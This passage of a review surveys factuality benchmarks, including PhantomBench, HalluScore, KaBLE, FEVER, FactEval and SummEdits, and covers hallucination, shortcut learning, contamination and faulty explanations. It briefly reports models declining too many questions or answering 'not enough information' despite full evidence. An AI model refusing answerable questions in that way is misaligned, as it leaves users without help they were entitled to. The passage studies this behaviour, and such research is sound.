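But the presumption can't be the whole explanation. "When did entermolecule chemistry originate?" presumes that the field exists just as much as a question about its meaning does. Yet Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucinated no more often on questions about dates than on questions about existence, and Llama 3.1 8B hallucinated much less often on the date questions. How easily a model can make up an answer also seems to matter, since the name "entermolecule chemistry" suggests a meaning but not a year. Jung and Gonen make a similar point about questions on a term's uses and the origin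 of its name, which allow many plausible answers and also produced high hallucination rates.

A model can get a low rate by declining too many questions. The researchers therefore asked the same questions about well-known real things, and most models declined less often on these than on the invented ones. But the models that declined most often on invented names, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to decline more often on real ones, so part of their good performance may come from a general reluctance to answer.

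Jung and Gonen argue that models' behaviour on invented names, such as "entermolecule chemistry", predicts their behaviour on rare real ones. This matters because few people will ever ask about the invented names, while many ask about rare diseases and obscure legal terms. They compared abstention rates across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of name. The rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.78 with those for rare names and 0.31 with those for common names. This supports their argument about abstention, but it doesn't show whether the models' answers about rare things were right.

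Web search reduces the problem. The researchers noticed that commercial chatbots with search often decline to describe an invented thing, probably because the search finds nothing. But a hospital or security agency may not allow a model to search the web, and a search for a rare real term may return a few pages that the model then misreads.

### False presuppositions in Arabic

A question can have a false premise even if everything it names is real. *HalluScore* (Alansari and Luqman, 2026) tested 17 models on 827 questions in Arabic, including 69 with false presuppositions. One asks when Saudi Arabia gained independence from colonial rule. Another asks what year the singers Mohammed Abdu and Umm Kulthum performed together, which they never did.

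Human annotators compared the models' replies with verified answers. They did not count "I don't know" or a cautiously worded answer as a hallucination. Questions with false presuppositions and deliberately confusing questions led every model to hallucinate. Plain knowledge questions produced the lowest hallucination rates.

The paper's results table groups the 69 questions with others meant to mislead, such as riddles and questions based on stereotypes, for a total of 360 "adversarial" questions. GPT-5 had the lowest hallucination rate on this group, 31.1%, compared with 25.2% on the whole benchmark. GPT-4o's rates were 44.7% and 41.2%, respectively. Alansari and Luqman describe the adversarial rates as consistently higher, but they were slightly lower for four of the 17 models (Grok 4, Noon and two versions of Qwen3).

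The way the researchers chose the questions raised all of these rates. From 1,153 questions, they kept the 327 on which at least three of the 17 models hallucinated. They then wrote 500 more to target the weaknesses they had seen, and scored the same 17 models on the combined set. GPT-5's 25% is therefore not an estimate of how often it hallucinates on ordinary Arabic questions.

Some of the questions describe situations that cannot occur. One question is whether a Muslim may fast on the tenth day of the month of Muharram if it coincides with Eid, though the two never fall on the same date. Some models gave a religious ruling without pointing out the contradiction.

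### KaBLE: confirming that someone holds a belief

PhantomBench and HalluScore usually build a false premise into the question. KaBLE (Knowledge and Belief Evaluation) states its false claims openly, often as somebody's belief. *Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) introduced KaBLE with results for 15 models, and a version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025 covers 24.

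The benchmark has 13 tasks of 1,000 questions each, and each task is split evenly between true and false statements. In verification tasks, the model must judge whether a statement is true, and in confirmation tasks, whether a person believes it. Other tasks cover what one person knows about another's knowledge.

For example, a confirmation question about a common misconception begins with "I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis," followed by "Do I believe that cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis?" The correct answer is yes, because the user has just said so, regardless of whether cracking knuckles causes arthritis. A model that replies "No, there is no good evidence for that" gets no credit, even though it is right about knuckles.

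GPT-4o confirmed the user's belief 98.2% of the time when it was true, but its accuracy fell to 64.4% when the belief was false. Suzgun and colleagues found that it scored about 87% on beliefs held by someone else. The accuracy of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that was not in the 2024 version, fell from over 90% to 14.4%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field.

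Stanford HAI also gives averages for false beliefs, with the models divided at the release of GPT-4o in May 2024:

| Models | The user holds the false belief | Someone else holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 52.5% | 79% |
| Newer | 62.6% | 95% |

The newer models did better in both cases, but the gap between the cases grew from 26.5 to about 32 points. According to Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), a press release about the published paper, the newer models' accuracy was only 1.6% lower when another person's belief was false than when it was true, compared with 15.5% lower for older models.

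KaBLE also tests the difference between believing and knowing. A person can believe something false but cannot know it, so "Mary knows that the bridge is safe" can be true only if the bridge is safe. Most models had trouble with this rule. The more recent models did well on questions about what one person knows about another's knowledge, but Stanford HAI warns that they may have been matching patterns in the wording.

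### What the failure shows about factual judgement

DeepSeek R1's results suggest that it can tell facts from falsehoods. It confirmed the user's belief more than 90% of the time when the belief was true, but only 14.4% of the time when it was false. A model that could not tell the difference would have confirmed both about equally often, so R1's answers must have depended heavily on whether the statements were true, or at least on how plausible they were.

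Someone could use R1's answers to these questions to check facts by reading "yes" as "true" and anything else as "false". The answers would be right for more than 90% of the true statements and 85.6% of the false ones, a balanced accuracy of about 88%. GPT-4o's answers, used the same way, would have a balanced accuracy of only 67%, although GPT-4o did far better on the task itself, where a model loses points when its judgement of the facts affects its answer.

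Nature Asia supports this reading, reporting that the models tended to correct users instead of acknowledging their beliefs. KaBLE's verification tasks also measure factual judgement directly. The newest models were more than 90% reliable at judging whether statements were true or false, according to Science Media Centre Spain's summary of the published paper.

A lack of knowledge also cannot explain the 32-point gap between the user and other people, because the facts about knuckles are the same whether the user or Mary has the false belief. One possible explanation is that developers train models to correct users' misconceptions, and that this training affects the answer even when the user hasn't asked for a correction. The wording may also contribute. People rarely ask "Do I believe this?" straight after saying that they do, so a model may treat the question as "Should I believe this?"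 Asking whether Mary believes something is much more ordinary. The published scores can't separate these two explanations.

The failure still matters in tasks such as summarising legal testimony, an example from Stanford HAI. If a witness believes that the car was red and the evidence shows that it was blue, the model has to report that the witness believes it was red. A fact-checker faces the same problem with claims attributed to named authors.

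Some accounts of the research misdescribe the error. Scimex's *Large language models still struggle to tell fact from opinion*, a summary for journalists, says that all the models "failed to correct the false belief", nearly the reverse of what happened. Stanford University (2025) wrote that models often fail to recognise when a person holds a false belief, which readers could take to mean that the models miss the falsehood. The chapter highlights in Stanford HAI's report put the KaBLE scores directly after AA-Omniscience's hallucination rates, as if both came from one benchmark.

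### Evidence from later models

DeepSeek R1 came out in January 2025, and Stanford HAI's 2026 report still relies on the scores from the 2025 paper. Those scores are weak evidence of how models from late 2026 would do. Other researchers have tested GPT-5 on false beliefs, but they used different tasks and beliefs held by other people, which were already the easier case in KaBLE.

In one such experiment, in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), models estimated where a character with a false belief about an object's location would look for it. GPT-5 gave a probability of about 100% to the place where the character believed the object was, even when the model had information that it was elsewhere. GPT-4o gave that place between 43% and about 77%, depending on the condition.

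GPT-5 passed fewer than 80% of the false-belief tasks in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026). Its results were similar whether it only had to answer questions or had to plan and act. Its near-perfect score in the other experiment may therefore be specific to that kind of story. Neither experiment tested whether a model will confirm a false belief that the user has just stated.

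### What it would take to pass both

In PhantomBench, a model fails if it accepts a false premise. In KaBLE's confirmation tasks, when the prompt states that someone holds a false belief, the model fails if it doesn't confirm that they hold it. A general tendency to agree with the user would cause errors in PhantomBench but help in these KaBLE tasks, and a general tendency to object would have the opposite effects.

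DeepSeek R1's results fit neither tendency. It hallucinated on 60.8% of HalluScore's adversarial questions, many of which invite the model to accept something false, but in KaBLE it usually failed to confirm that users held the false beliefs they stated. The comparison is rough because HalluScore is in Arabic and only some of its adversarial questions have false presuppositions. But it suggests that making a model more or less agreeable would not be enough for it to pass both tests.

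Dr Coll, an outside researcher quoted by The Independent, suggested training models to be more cautious, which might reduce hallucinations but also make the models less useful. Greater caution should lower a model's hallucination rate on PhantomBench, but it wouldn't help a model confirm a belief in KaBLE, where the prompt already supplies the answer.

To pass both benchmarks, a model has to work out whether the answer depends on the doubtful statement being true. "Where was entermolecule chemistry discovered?" has no answer unless the field exists, so the model should check that the field exists first and say if it has no information about it. If the prompt is "Mary believes that entermolecule chemistry was discovered in Vienna. Where does Mary think it was discovered?", the answer is Vienna whether or not the field exists. The model can add that it has no information about the field, but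 it should still answer the question.

The same approach works for the question about knuckles. "Yes, you believe that, but the evidence is against it" answers the question and corrects the misconception. It is more useful to the person than a bare "yes", which would earn full marks, or a bare correction, which would earn none.

Models already have some of the skills this requires. Gemini 3.6 Flash recognises most invented terms as invented when asked whether they exist, and the newer models in KaBLE correctly report other people's false beliefs 95% of the time. A developer could have a model check that a term exists before explaining it, although it might then reject some rare but real terms.

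A test of both abilities would need controls against simple strategies. A model that declined every question would get a perfect score on PhantomBench, so the test would also need questions about real things. A model that always said "yes" would get a perfect score on KaBLE's belief-confirmation questions, but KaBLE already controls for this with verification tasks that include false statements.

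## Verdicts reached without the evidence: FEVER

When a benchmark supplies evidence, a model can still reach the official verdict without using it. The claim's wording may reveal the verdict, or the model's training data may have included the fact or the test item itself. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these cases. Researchers have studied this problem closely on FEVER, a collection of claims made from Wikipedia sentences.

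### How people wrote and labelled the claims

Thorne and colleagues gave a team of 50 trained annotators sentences from the introductions of about 50,000 popular Wikipedia pages. The annotators wrote claims that each contained one fact from a sentence, then altered those claims in six ways: rewording them, negating them, making them more general, making them more specific, replacing something in them with a similar thing, or replacing it with a dissimilar one.

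In trials, most annotators had trouble negating a claim without simply adding "not". The researchers gave them more examples and had the software highlight the word to discourage its use.

Half of the team also labelled claims as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They knew which page a claim was about but not which sentence it came from. They had to mark the sentences that justified a verdict of "supported" or "refuted", and they could not use their own knowledge. If the evidence describes Shakira only as a Colombian singer, the claim "Shakira is Canadian" gets "not enough information", because a person can hold two citizenships.

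Thorne and colleagues' best system matched the official verdict on 50.9% of the test claims. Its score fell to 31.9% when it also had to find the right evidence for "supported" and "refuted" verdicts. Part of this drop reflects incomplete annotation, since the regular annotators found only 72% of the evidence that experts with no suggested time limit found. But the system may also have reached some of the right verdicts without using the evidence.

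### What the wording gives away

Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, tested whether a model could judge FEVER's claims without seeing the evidence. They trained BERT, an early language model that researchers adapt to particular tasks, on the claims and labels alone. It labelled 61.7% of new claims correctly. The three labels were equally common, so guessing would have scored 33.3%. The leading system that read the evidence scored 69.7%.

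Certain phrases reveal a great deal. Only about 20% of the claims in FEVER's training set are refuted, but the share is far higher among claims with these phrases:

| Phrase in the claim | Refuted, training set | Refuted, development set |
|---|---|---|
| "did not" | 83% | 90% |
| "yet to" | 90% | 96% |
| "refused to" | 87% | 97% |
| "only ever" | 86% | 82% |

These phrases probably come from annotators turning true claims into false ones. An annotator who needs a false claim based on a page about a Los Angeles gang member can easily write "Stanley Williams stayed in Cuba his whole life", but few people would write such a sentence for any other reason.

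A classifier that sees only the claim could succeed by knowing facts or by learning patterns in FEVER. To separate the two explanations, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of classifier twice. It scored 57.3% with word representations learned from a large body of other text and 54.1% with random ones, which carry no knowledge of the world. Most of its advantage over guessing therefore came from patterns in FEVER.

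Even if a shortcut exists, a model may not use it when evidence is available. *Elastic weight consolidation for better bias inoculation* (2020) reports scores for RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, with and without evidence. Evidence raised its accuracy on all three labels from 61.5% to 88.9%, so the model clearly used it. When the "not enough information" claims were removed, accuracy was 79.1% without evidence and 92.2% with it. A model that scores 92% on this easier version may therefore still have judged many claims by their wording.

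### One symmetric group, step by step

Schuster and colleagues then wrote a test on which the wording of a claim is no help. They started with a claim and its evidence from FEVER, and wrote a second claim and a second piece of evidence that reverse the facts. In one group, the original claim is that Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers, and the evidence refutes it:

| | Evidence 1: he played point guard for the Lakers for 13 seasons | Evidence 2: he played for the Giants and no other team |
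|---|---|---|
| Claim A: "Magic Johnson did not play for the Lakers" | Refuted (original pair) | Supported |
| Claim B: "Magic Johnson played for the Lakers" | Supported | Refuted |

A classifier that labels any claim containing "did not" as "refuted" is right about claim A with the first evidence and wrong with the second. Whichever label it gives claim B, it is also right with only one of the two pieces of evidence, so it scores two out of four.

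A model that ignores the evidence and relies on learned facts about Johnson's career will label claim A refuted and claim B supported both times. Both labels are right with the first evidence and wrong with the second, so this model also scores two out of four. Only a model that combines the claim with the evidence can get all four right.

The full set has 956 pairs in 239 such groups. Two people labelled 285 of the pairs and agreed with the official answers 94% of the time, so the invented facts did not make the task unreasonable for human readers. Three classifiers trained on FEVER did much worse on the new pairs than on FEVER's own supported and refuted claims:

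| Classifier | FEVER claims | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| NSMN, the leading system in FEVER's competition | 81.8% | 58.7% |
| ESIM | 80.8% | 55.9% |
| BERT | 86.2% | 58.3% |

NSMN's 58.7% shows that it used the evidence some of the time, although scores below 60% are close to guessing on a test with two labels. The scores leave out the original pairs, and Schuster and colleagues had chosen only originals that NSMN got right. In the Magic Johnson group, a classifier that ignores the evidence and gets the original pair right must get the other pair with claim A wrong, and exactly one of the two pairs with claim B right. It would score one out of three on the new pairs, well below NSMN's score.

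The researchers also tried to remove the shortcut by giving more weight during training to claims that break the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not". BERT's accuracy on the new pairs rose from 58.3% to 61.6%. Its accuracy on FEVER's own claims fell from 86.2% to 84.6%, which is to be expected because the same phrases had helped it predict the right answers there. Other methods did somewhat better. The best one compared in *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) scored 66.3%, against 55.1% for an ordinary BERT.

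VitaminC, a later dataset, uses a similar idea. *A Review on Fact Extraction and Verification* (2020) describes it as containing pairs of similarly worded pieces of evidence, one supporting a claim and the other contradicting it. The review advises developers of fact-checking applications not to test their systems on FEVER alone.

### Small changes to the claim: FactEval

A model that relies on a claim's wording may also fail when the wording changes but the meaning does not. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) altered FEVER claims in 16 ways and left the evidence unchanged. Some changes affect words, such as turning "did not" into "didn't", spelling out numbers, repeating a word or adding "and true is true" three times. Others affect characters, as in "5candal is a M3xican band".

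They tested BERT, trained on FEVER, and three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters that had no such training. These are some of the accuracies, with six labelled examples in the prompts for Llama and Mistral:

| Change to the claim | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.0% | 66.6% | 83.8% |
| Contractions | 81.4% | 63.3% | 81.9% |
| Typing errors | 75.0% | 59.0% | 78.2% |
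| "and true is true" added | 80.3% | 41.2% | 77.5% |
| Half of the characters replaced by look-alikes such as 3 for E | 48.7% | 38.2% | 43.0% |

BERT had the highest accuracy on the original claims but lost more accuracy than Mistral under the first two kinds of change. Llama did much worse when the tautology was added. The third language model, Gemma 7B, also lost accuracy, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about which of its scores came from prompts with examples.

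BERT's 13-point loss from contractions is suspicious. BERT scored between 81.3% and 81.9% after each of five mild changes, including adding contractions, expanding them and writing numbers out. Few nine-word claims contain both a number and something to contract, so these changes should affect different claims and produce different losses. The altered claims may also have differed from the originals in some other way, since several of the printed examples have lost their capital letters. If such a difference caused the 13-point loss, the typing errors themselves lowered BERT's score by about 6 points rather than 19.

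Some alterations also change a claim's meaning. Swapping characters turned "1997 was the year No Way Out was released" into a claim about 1979, but the official answer stayed "supported". Llama and Gemma reasonably changed their verdicts to "refuted", but the test counted this as an error.

FactEval shows that these models' verdicts depend on spelling and form, but it exaggerates the effect of the mildest changes. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier. Adding altered claims to BERT's training raised its score from 48.7% to 77.1% on claims with half of their characters replaced.

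### Remembering the answer and knowing the fact

Contamination, the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data, also lets a model reach a verdict without using the evidence. It is easy to confuse with ordinary knowledge. Suppose FEVER's published files list "Shakira is Canadian" with the label "not enough information", as its rules require. A model that had memorised the files would give that label. A model that had been trained only on other text about Shakira would probably answer "refuted", because she is Colombian. Neither answer depends on the evidence supplied, but only the first indicates that the model had seen the benchmark.

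The most direct test is to search the training data for long runs of words from the benchmark. *WinoWhat* (2025), which examines a commonsense benchmark, notes that the search requires access to all the training data and can miss rephrased items. Removing every copy is also hard. According to *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026), new benchmarks quickly spread to code repositories, discussion forums and derivative datasets.

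People without access to a model's training data can check for memorisation by rewording the test items. A model that has memorised the original wording should then be less accurate. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used GPT-4o to reword 100 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects. The average accuracy of six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on the reworded questions, and to 54.5% when the questions also described people and things indirectly instead of naming them.

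This is weak evidence of memorisation. An indirect description makes a question harder even for someone who has never seen it, and GPT-4o may have introduced mistakes. GPT-4o's own accuracy did not fall. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, which suggests a fault in the test.

The same researchers also hid one of the wrong options in each question and asked the models to supply it. Knowing the subject helps a model identify the right answer, but not the wrong answers the examiner wrote. On average, the models reproduced the hidden option word for word 14% of the time. This test separates memory of a benchmark from knowledge better than rewording does, although some wrong options are easy to guess from the others.

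Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothetical Documents or Knowledge Leakage?*, asked seven models to write a passage about each claim before searching for evidence. For 68% to 84% of FEVER claims, depending on the model and the prompt, the passage contained a sentence that followed from the official evidence. The researchers then used GPT-4o-mini's passages to search Wikipedia and gave the results to a verifier. Its macro F1 was 58.4 on claims whose passages contained such a sentence and 44.9 on the rest.

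These results show that models know many of the facts behind FEVER, as expected for claims drawn from popular Wikipedia pages, but not that they have memorised its labels. The scores may also differ because facts that a model remembers are often well documented and easier to find.

### Claims newer than the model

A claim published after a model's training ended cannot have been in its training data. In *RealFactBench* (2025), GPT-4o was right about 70.1% of claims from before 2024 and 48.7% of a more recent set. But the recent claims may have been harder for other reasons, and a new claim can be about something that happened before training ended.

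*Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers collected 901 claims that professional fact-checkers had examined in the last three months of 2025, then asked six models to write a fact-checking article about each from memory. GPT-4o-mini, one of the six, listed the evidence in each article and in the human fact-checkers' article on the same claim. The researchers flagged a claim if the two lists were similar enough on three measures.

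They flagged 17.1% of the claims for GPT-5.2, whose knowledge ends in August 2025, and 29.3% for Qwen3.5-122B, whose cut-off is unknown. One claim from December 2025 was that an English town had cancelled its New Year's Eve fireworks so that a walrus could sleep. Scarborough had done this in 2022. Another was that Barron Trump had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model can work out from his birth date and the US Constitution's minimum age for senators that he will be too young, which makes the announcement unlikely but not impossible.

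He and colleagues call the flagged claims contaminated, but the measure tests whether a model knows the evidence, not whether it has seen the benchmark. With web search, all six models did better on these claims than on the others. Gemini 3 Flash had a macro F1 of 61.2 on the claims flagged for it and 49.9 on the rest. GPT-5.2 scored 57.7 and 52.8, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The ranking also changed, with Gemini 3 Flash scoring highest on the flagged claims and GPT-5.2 on the rest. On the 154 claims that none of the three measures flagged for any model, DeepSeek-V3.2 came first with 55.9. A benchmark of recent claims can therefore still favour models that retain more information from training, and a claim's date alone does not show whether a model already has enough information to judge it.

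### Taking the evidence away

Deng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation*, tested more directly whether models use evidence. They gave models FEVER claims with the relevant text and asked for a verdict and the sentences that justified it. They then removed those sentences and asked again, removing cited evidence four times in all. A model that relies on the text should switch to "not enough information" once the evidence is gone.

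| Model | Accuracy kept after one removal | After four |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on FEVER | 89% | 89% |

Here accuracy means agreement with the original verdict, so a high figure is bad. A model can legitimately reach the same verdict after one removal, because the remaining text may contain other evidence for it. That explanation is less plausible after four removals, when Gemini had almost stopped giving verdicts.

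Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence to memory. A simpler explanation for the model trained on FEVER is that its training included only supported and refuted claims, with no examples where "not enough information" was the right answer. The model could also have learned the give-away phrases, which remain in the claim after the evidence is removed.

The remedy was to include each training claim twice, once with its evidence and once without, and to train the model to answer "not enough information" when the evidence was missing. After this training, the model kept less than 1% of its accuracy when its cited evidence was removed. With the evidence in place, it still classified 95.7% of the claims correctly.

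Models also make the opposite error of being too cautious. In experiments on FEVER and AVeriTeC, Pavlíček and colleagues showed that a system can answer "not enough information" even when it has the complete evidence.

### When knowledge of the world is a legitimate aid

One reply to these findings is that human fact-checkers also use what they already know, and a model that immediately recognises a false claim is useful. Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026) make this case in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking without Retrieval*. They define a task in which the model is given only the claim and estimates the probability that it is true. This avoids the delay and errors of a search, and they suggest using the estimates to reward truthful output in training.

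How well models judge claims without evidence depends on the claims. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, tested five open models with and without evidence. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims checked against Wikipedia, accuracy was 61% to 64% without evidence and 76% to 82% with it. On ClimateFEVER, a set of claims about the climate, accuracy was 72% to 83% without evidence and 79% to 85% with it. The ClimateFEVER scores look better than they are, because the published recall figures imply that about 70% of its claims have the same label.

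The reply holds for someone who wants to know whether a claim about a stable, well-documented fact is true, and for a system that sorts many claims before a person checks the doubtful ones. Stored knowledge can also improve a search. In the experiment by He and colleagues, Qwen3.5 changed the direction of its searches an average of 0.89 times per claim when its stored knowledge already included the evidence, and 1.24 times when it didn't.

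A model's memory is less reliable for facts that change. The claim "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", an example from Schuster and colleagues, was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019. A model whose training ended that June would have learned the old answer, and a current page would correct it only if the model gave the page priority over its memory.

The reply fails when the question is whether a particular document supports a claim, as when an editor checks a footnote or a developer looks for hallucinations in a summary. A model that fills gaps in the document from memory hides the errors they are looking for.

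Even so, reading a document takes some background knowledge. If a document says that a company's founder was born in Lyon, a reader needs to know that Lyon is in France to conclude that the founder was born in France. FEVER's rule about Shakira also relies on background knowledge, because the annotator must know that dual citizenship exists. Such knowledge is legitimate here when it helps interpret what the document states, but not when it replaces a missing statement.

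The other two shortcuts are unjustified whatever the verifier is used for. A memorised label does not help with a claim outside the benchmark, and the phrase "did not" predicts falsehood in FEVER because of how its annotators altered claims.

Training a model to depend on the evidence can also lower its accuracy. Deng and colleagues compared their full method with a version that left out the training examples without evidence. On ClimateFEVER, accuracy was 74.9% with the full method and 84.8% with the other version. When the sentences it had cited were removed, the model trained with the full method kept 4% of its accuracy, compared with 92% for the other version. The test had no claims with the official answer "not enough information", so every abstention counted as an error. An editor checking footnotes might accept the lower accuracy, but a reader who only wants to know whether a climate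 claim is true would do better with the other version.

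## Correct verdicts with wrong explanations: SummEdits

Deng and colleagues removed the evidence to test whether models use it. Researchers can also ask a model to explain its verdict. A model that labels a summary as contradicting an article should be able to identify the contradiction, which a person can then check. Laban, Kryściński and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs as Factual Reasoners*, asked language models from early 2023 for such explanations and found that many correct verdicts came with missing, irrelevant or false ones. They also found wrong labels in an existing benchmark and built a new one, SummEdits, with more reliable labels.

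In these tests, the model reads a document and a summary and decides whether the summary is factually consistent with the document. A single unsupported or contradicted detail makes a summary inconsistent, but leaving something out does not.

### A lean towards "consistent"

The first experiment used 150 items from FactCC, a collection of news articles paired with one-sentence summaries. Of these sentences, 25 were correct. A program had put an error into each of the other 125 by negating the sentence or by swapping a number, date, name or pronoun, with 25 sentences for each type of error. Laban and colleagues tried several kinds of prompt on 17 language models. These are the shares of sentences classified correctly, averaged over the prompts:

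| Sentence | Average of 17 models | LLaMA-13B | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 82% | 89% | 86% | 72% |
| Negated | 56% | 14% | 82% | 89% |
| Wrong number | 49% | 13% | 84% | 90% |
| Wrong date | 45% | 10% | 75% | 82% |
| Wrong name | 44% | 14% | 77% | 80% |
| Wrong pronoun | 39% | 13% | 74% | 78% |

On average, the models accepted 82% of the correct sentences but also 53% of the false ones, so they were biased towards the verdict "consistent". This is a serious fault in a checker, because the errors it misses reach the reader.

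The models differed widely around this average. LLaMA-13B labeled almost everything consistent and could barely tell correct sentences from false ones. GPT-4 leaned only slightly towards "consistent", and Claude v1.3 leaned towards "inconsistent". With only 25 correct sentences in the test, differences of a few points between models mean little.

Two older programs built for this task, SummaC and QAFactEval, had balanced accuracies of 96.8% and 93.6%. GPT-4 scored 91.3% with its best kind of prompt, a short description of the task. Telling GPT-4 to act as a fact-checking journalist lowered its score to 66.3%.

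Laban and colleagues also asked the models to look for one type of error and ignore the rest. In the test for wrong names, all 125 sentences contained some error, and 25 had a wrong name. GPT-4 flagged 96% of the sentences with a wrong name, but only 20.5% of all the sentences it flagged had one. If it had flagged every sentence, that figure would have been 20%. GPT-4 could tell that something was wrong, but it did not separate wrong names from other errors.

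### What the models gave as reasons

Hired annotators then read more than 3,600 explanations that 16 of the models gave after correctly calling a sentence inconsistent. Without knowing which model had written each explanation, they labelled it as entirely correct, partially correct, missing, unrelated or incorrect. On about 200 explanations that more than one person labelled, Cohen's kappa was 0.72, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

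Only GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and Google's Bard explained the error correctly more than half the time. Nine of the 16 models did so less than 10% of the time.

With the simplest prompts, GPT-3.5 had a higher balanced accuracy than Claude v1.3 (84.3% versus 76.4%) but gave only about half as many correct explanations. Choosing a checker by accuracy alone would therefore have meant picking the model that was worse at explaining what was wrong.

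In one test item, the article reports that Mary Berry, a judge on a television baking show, announced that "she" would not stay when the show moved to Channel 4, citing loyalty to the BBC. The summary is the same except that it calls her "he". GPT-4 identified the wrong pronoun. Claude v1.3 did too, but it also listed the remark about loyalty as an error, although the article supports it.

Alpaca-13B's verdict, "inconsistent", was correct and would count as such in a test of accuracy. But its explanation was that the article does not mention Berry announcing that she would leave. This is a false statement about the article, presented as fact, so it is itself a hallucination. It might lead an editor to delete a sentence that needed only a one-word correction. If the editor checked the article and found the announcement, they might instead decide that the summary was right and keep the wrong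 pronoun.

Explanation scores were low partly because some older models, such as OpenAI's Davinci-001, often gave a verdict without the explanation the prompt asked for. Davinci-003 and MPT-7B-Chat correctly explained similar shares of the errors (24% and 21%), but when they failed, Davinci-003 was more likely to give no explanation and MPT-7B-Chat to give one with faulty reasoning. Laban and colleagues consider a missing explanation less harmful than a plausible false one.

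A wrong explanation also doesn't prove that the verdict was a lucky guess. A model may respond to a real error but describe it badly, because its stated reason need not reflect how it reached the verdict. Users still have to rely on that explanation, however.

### Wrong labels in AggreFact

Explanations can also expose mistakes in a benchmark. In AggreFact, a collection of model-written news summaries labelled by people, GPT-4 called 101 summaries inconsistent when the official label was "consistent". An annotator read GPT-4's explanations and found that 80 of them identified a real error in the summary, even though all 80 verdicts had counted as mistakes under the official labels.

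Laban and colleagues give the share of mislabelled items as "7+%" in their introduction and as at least 6% later. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that AggreFact's test sets contain 558 summaries from each of two news sources. If the audit covered those 1,116 summaries, the 80 mislabelled ones are 7.2% of them, which fits the higher figure. For 80 to be only 6%, the audit would have had to cover about 1,333 summaries.

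Either way, the figure is a minimum, because the audit could not find errors that both GPT-4 and the original annotators missed, or correct summaries labeled "inconsistent". The annotator rejected 21 of the 101 explanations, but may have accepted some of the others because they were persuasive.

DAE, an older specialised program, had the highest balanced accuracy on AggreFact at 76.0%, compared with 73.6% for GPT-4. Correcting the 80 wrong labels could easily reverse that order.

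DeFacto, another dataset, has the same problem. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) had a model suggest possible errors in 500 DeFacto summaries labelled "consistent". They reviewed the suggestions themselves and found that 128 of the summaries contained errors.

### How SummEdits works

Laban and colleagues concluded that labels go wrong because annotators have to read a long document and compare every detail of a new summary with it. Their method for SummEdits reduces this work:

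1. An annotator reads a document and a short summary of it, called the seed summary, and rejects the summary if it has a factual error or is badly written.
2. GPT-3.5 produces about 30 versions of the seed summary, each with small changes.
3. The same annotator labels each version as consistent, inconsistent or borderline. "Borderline" covers unclear edits and any that depend on interpretation.
4. The researchers remove the borderline versions and keep the rest.

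For example, one seed summary describes a new method that improves image-generating models when training data is limited. Changing "novel" to "new" and "boosts" to "improves" leaves the summary consistent, but changing "limited" to "abundant" makes it inconsistent. The annotator already knows the seed summary is right, so they only need to check the changed words.

SummEdits contains 6,348 summaries from ten fields, including news, US bills, Shakespeare's plays, meetings and sales calls. About 37% are consistent. Only 58% of the seed summaries passed the first step. ChatGPT wrote the seed summaries in five of the fields, and 17.8% of those summaries had factual errors.

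At least a fifth of the items in each field had more than one annotator. The average kappa was 0.82 with all three labels and rose to 0.92 after the researchers removed every item that any annotator had called borderline. The figure of about 0.9 in the published paper, *SummEdits* (Laban, Kryscinski and colleagues, 2023), therefore describes the clear cases, and is higher partly because it leaves out the items people found hardest to settle.

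The annotation took about 150 hours and cost about $3,000, or less than 50 cents per item. Annotators of FRANK, an earlier benchmark, needed about 30 minutes per item, which would cost $10 at the same rate of pay.

### The gap between GPT-4 and people

GPT-4 had a balanced accuracy of 82.4% on SummEdits, compared with an estimated 90.9% for people. The next-best model, GPT-3.5, scored 71.3%. SummaC and QAFactEval, which had beaten GPT-4 on FactCC, scored 58.8% and 65.7%. They may have been too closely fitted to the simple errors that FactCC's program produces.

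The 8.5-point gap between GPT-4 and people exaggerates the difference in ability, because the annotators had already checked the seed summary and could see it while they judged the edits. When GPT-4 also had the seed summary, its score rose to 88.9%, only 2 points below the estimate for people. Laban and colleagues did not measure how well people would do without it.

The human estimate also comes from items that several people annotated, so it largely reflects how often the annotators agreed. A model that scored above 90.9% would not necessarily be better than a careful reader at finding errors.

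### What the method leaves out

Removing the borderline versions probably had little effect on the scores, because they made up only about 6% of the edits. If GPT-4 had been right on half of them, keeping them would have lowered its score by about 2 points.

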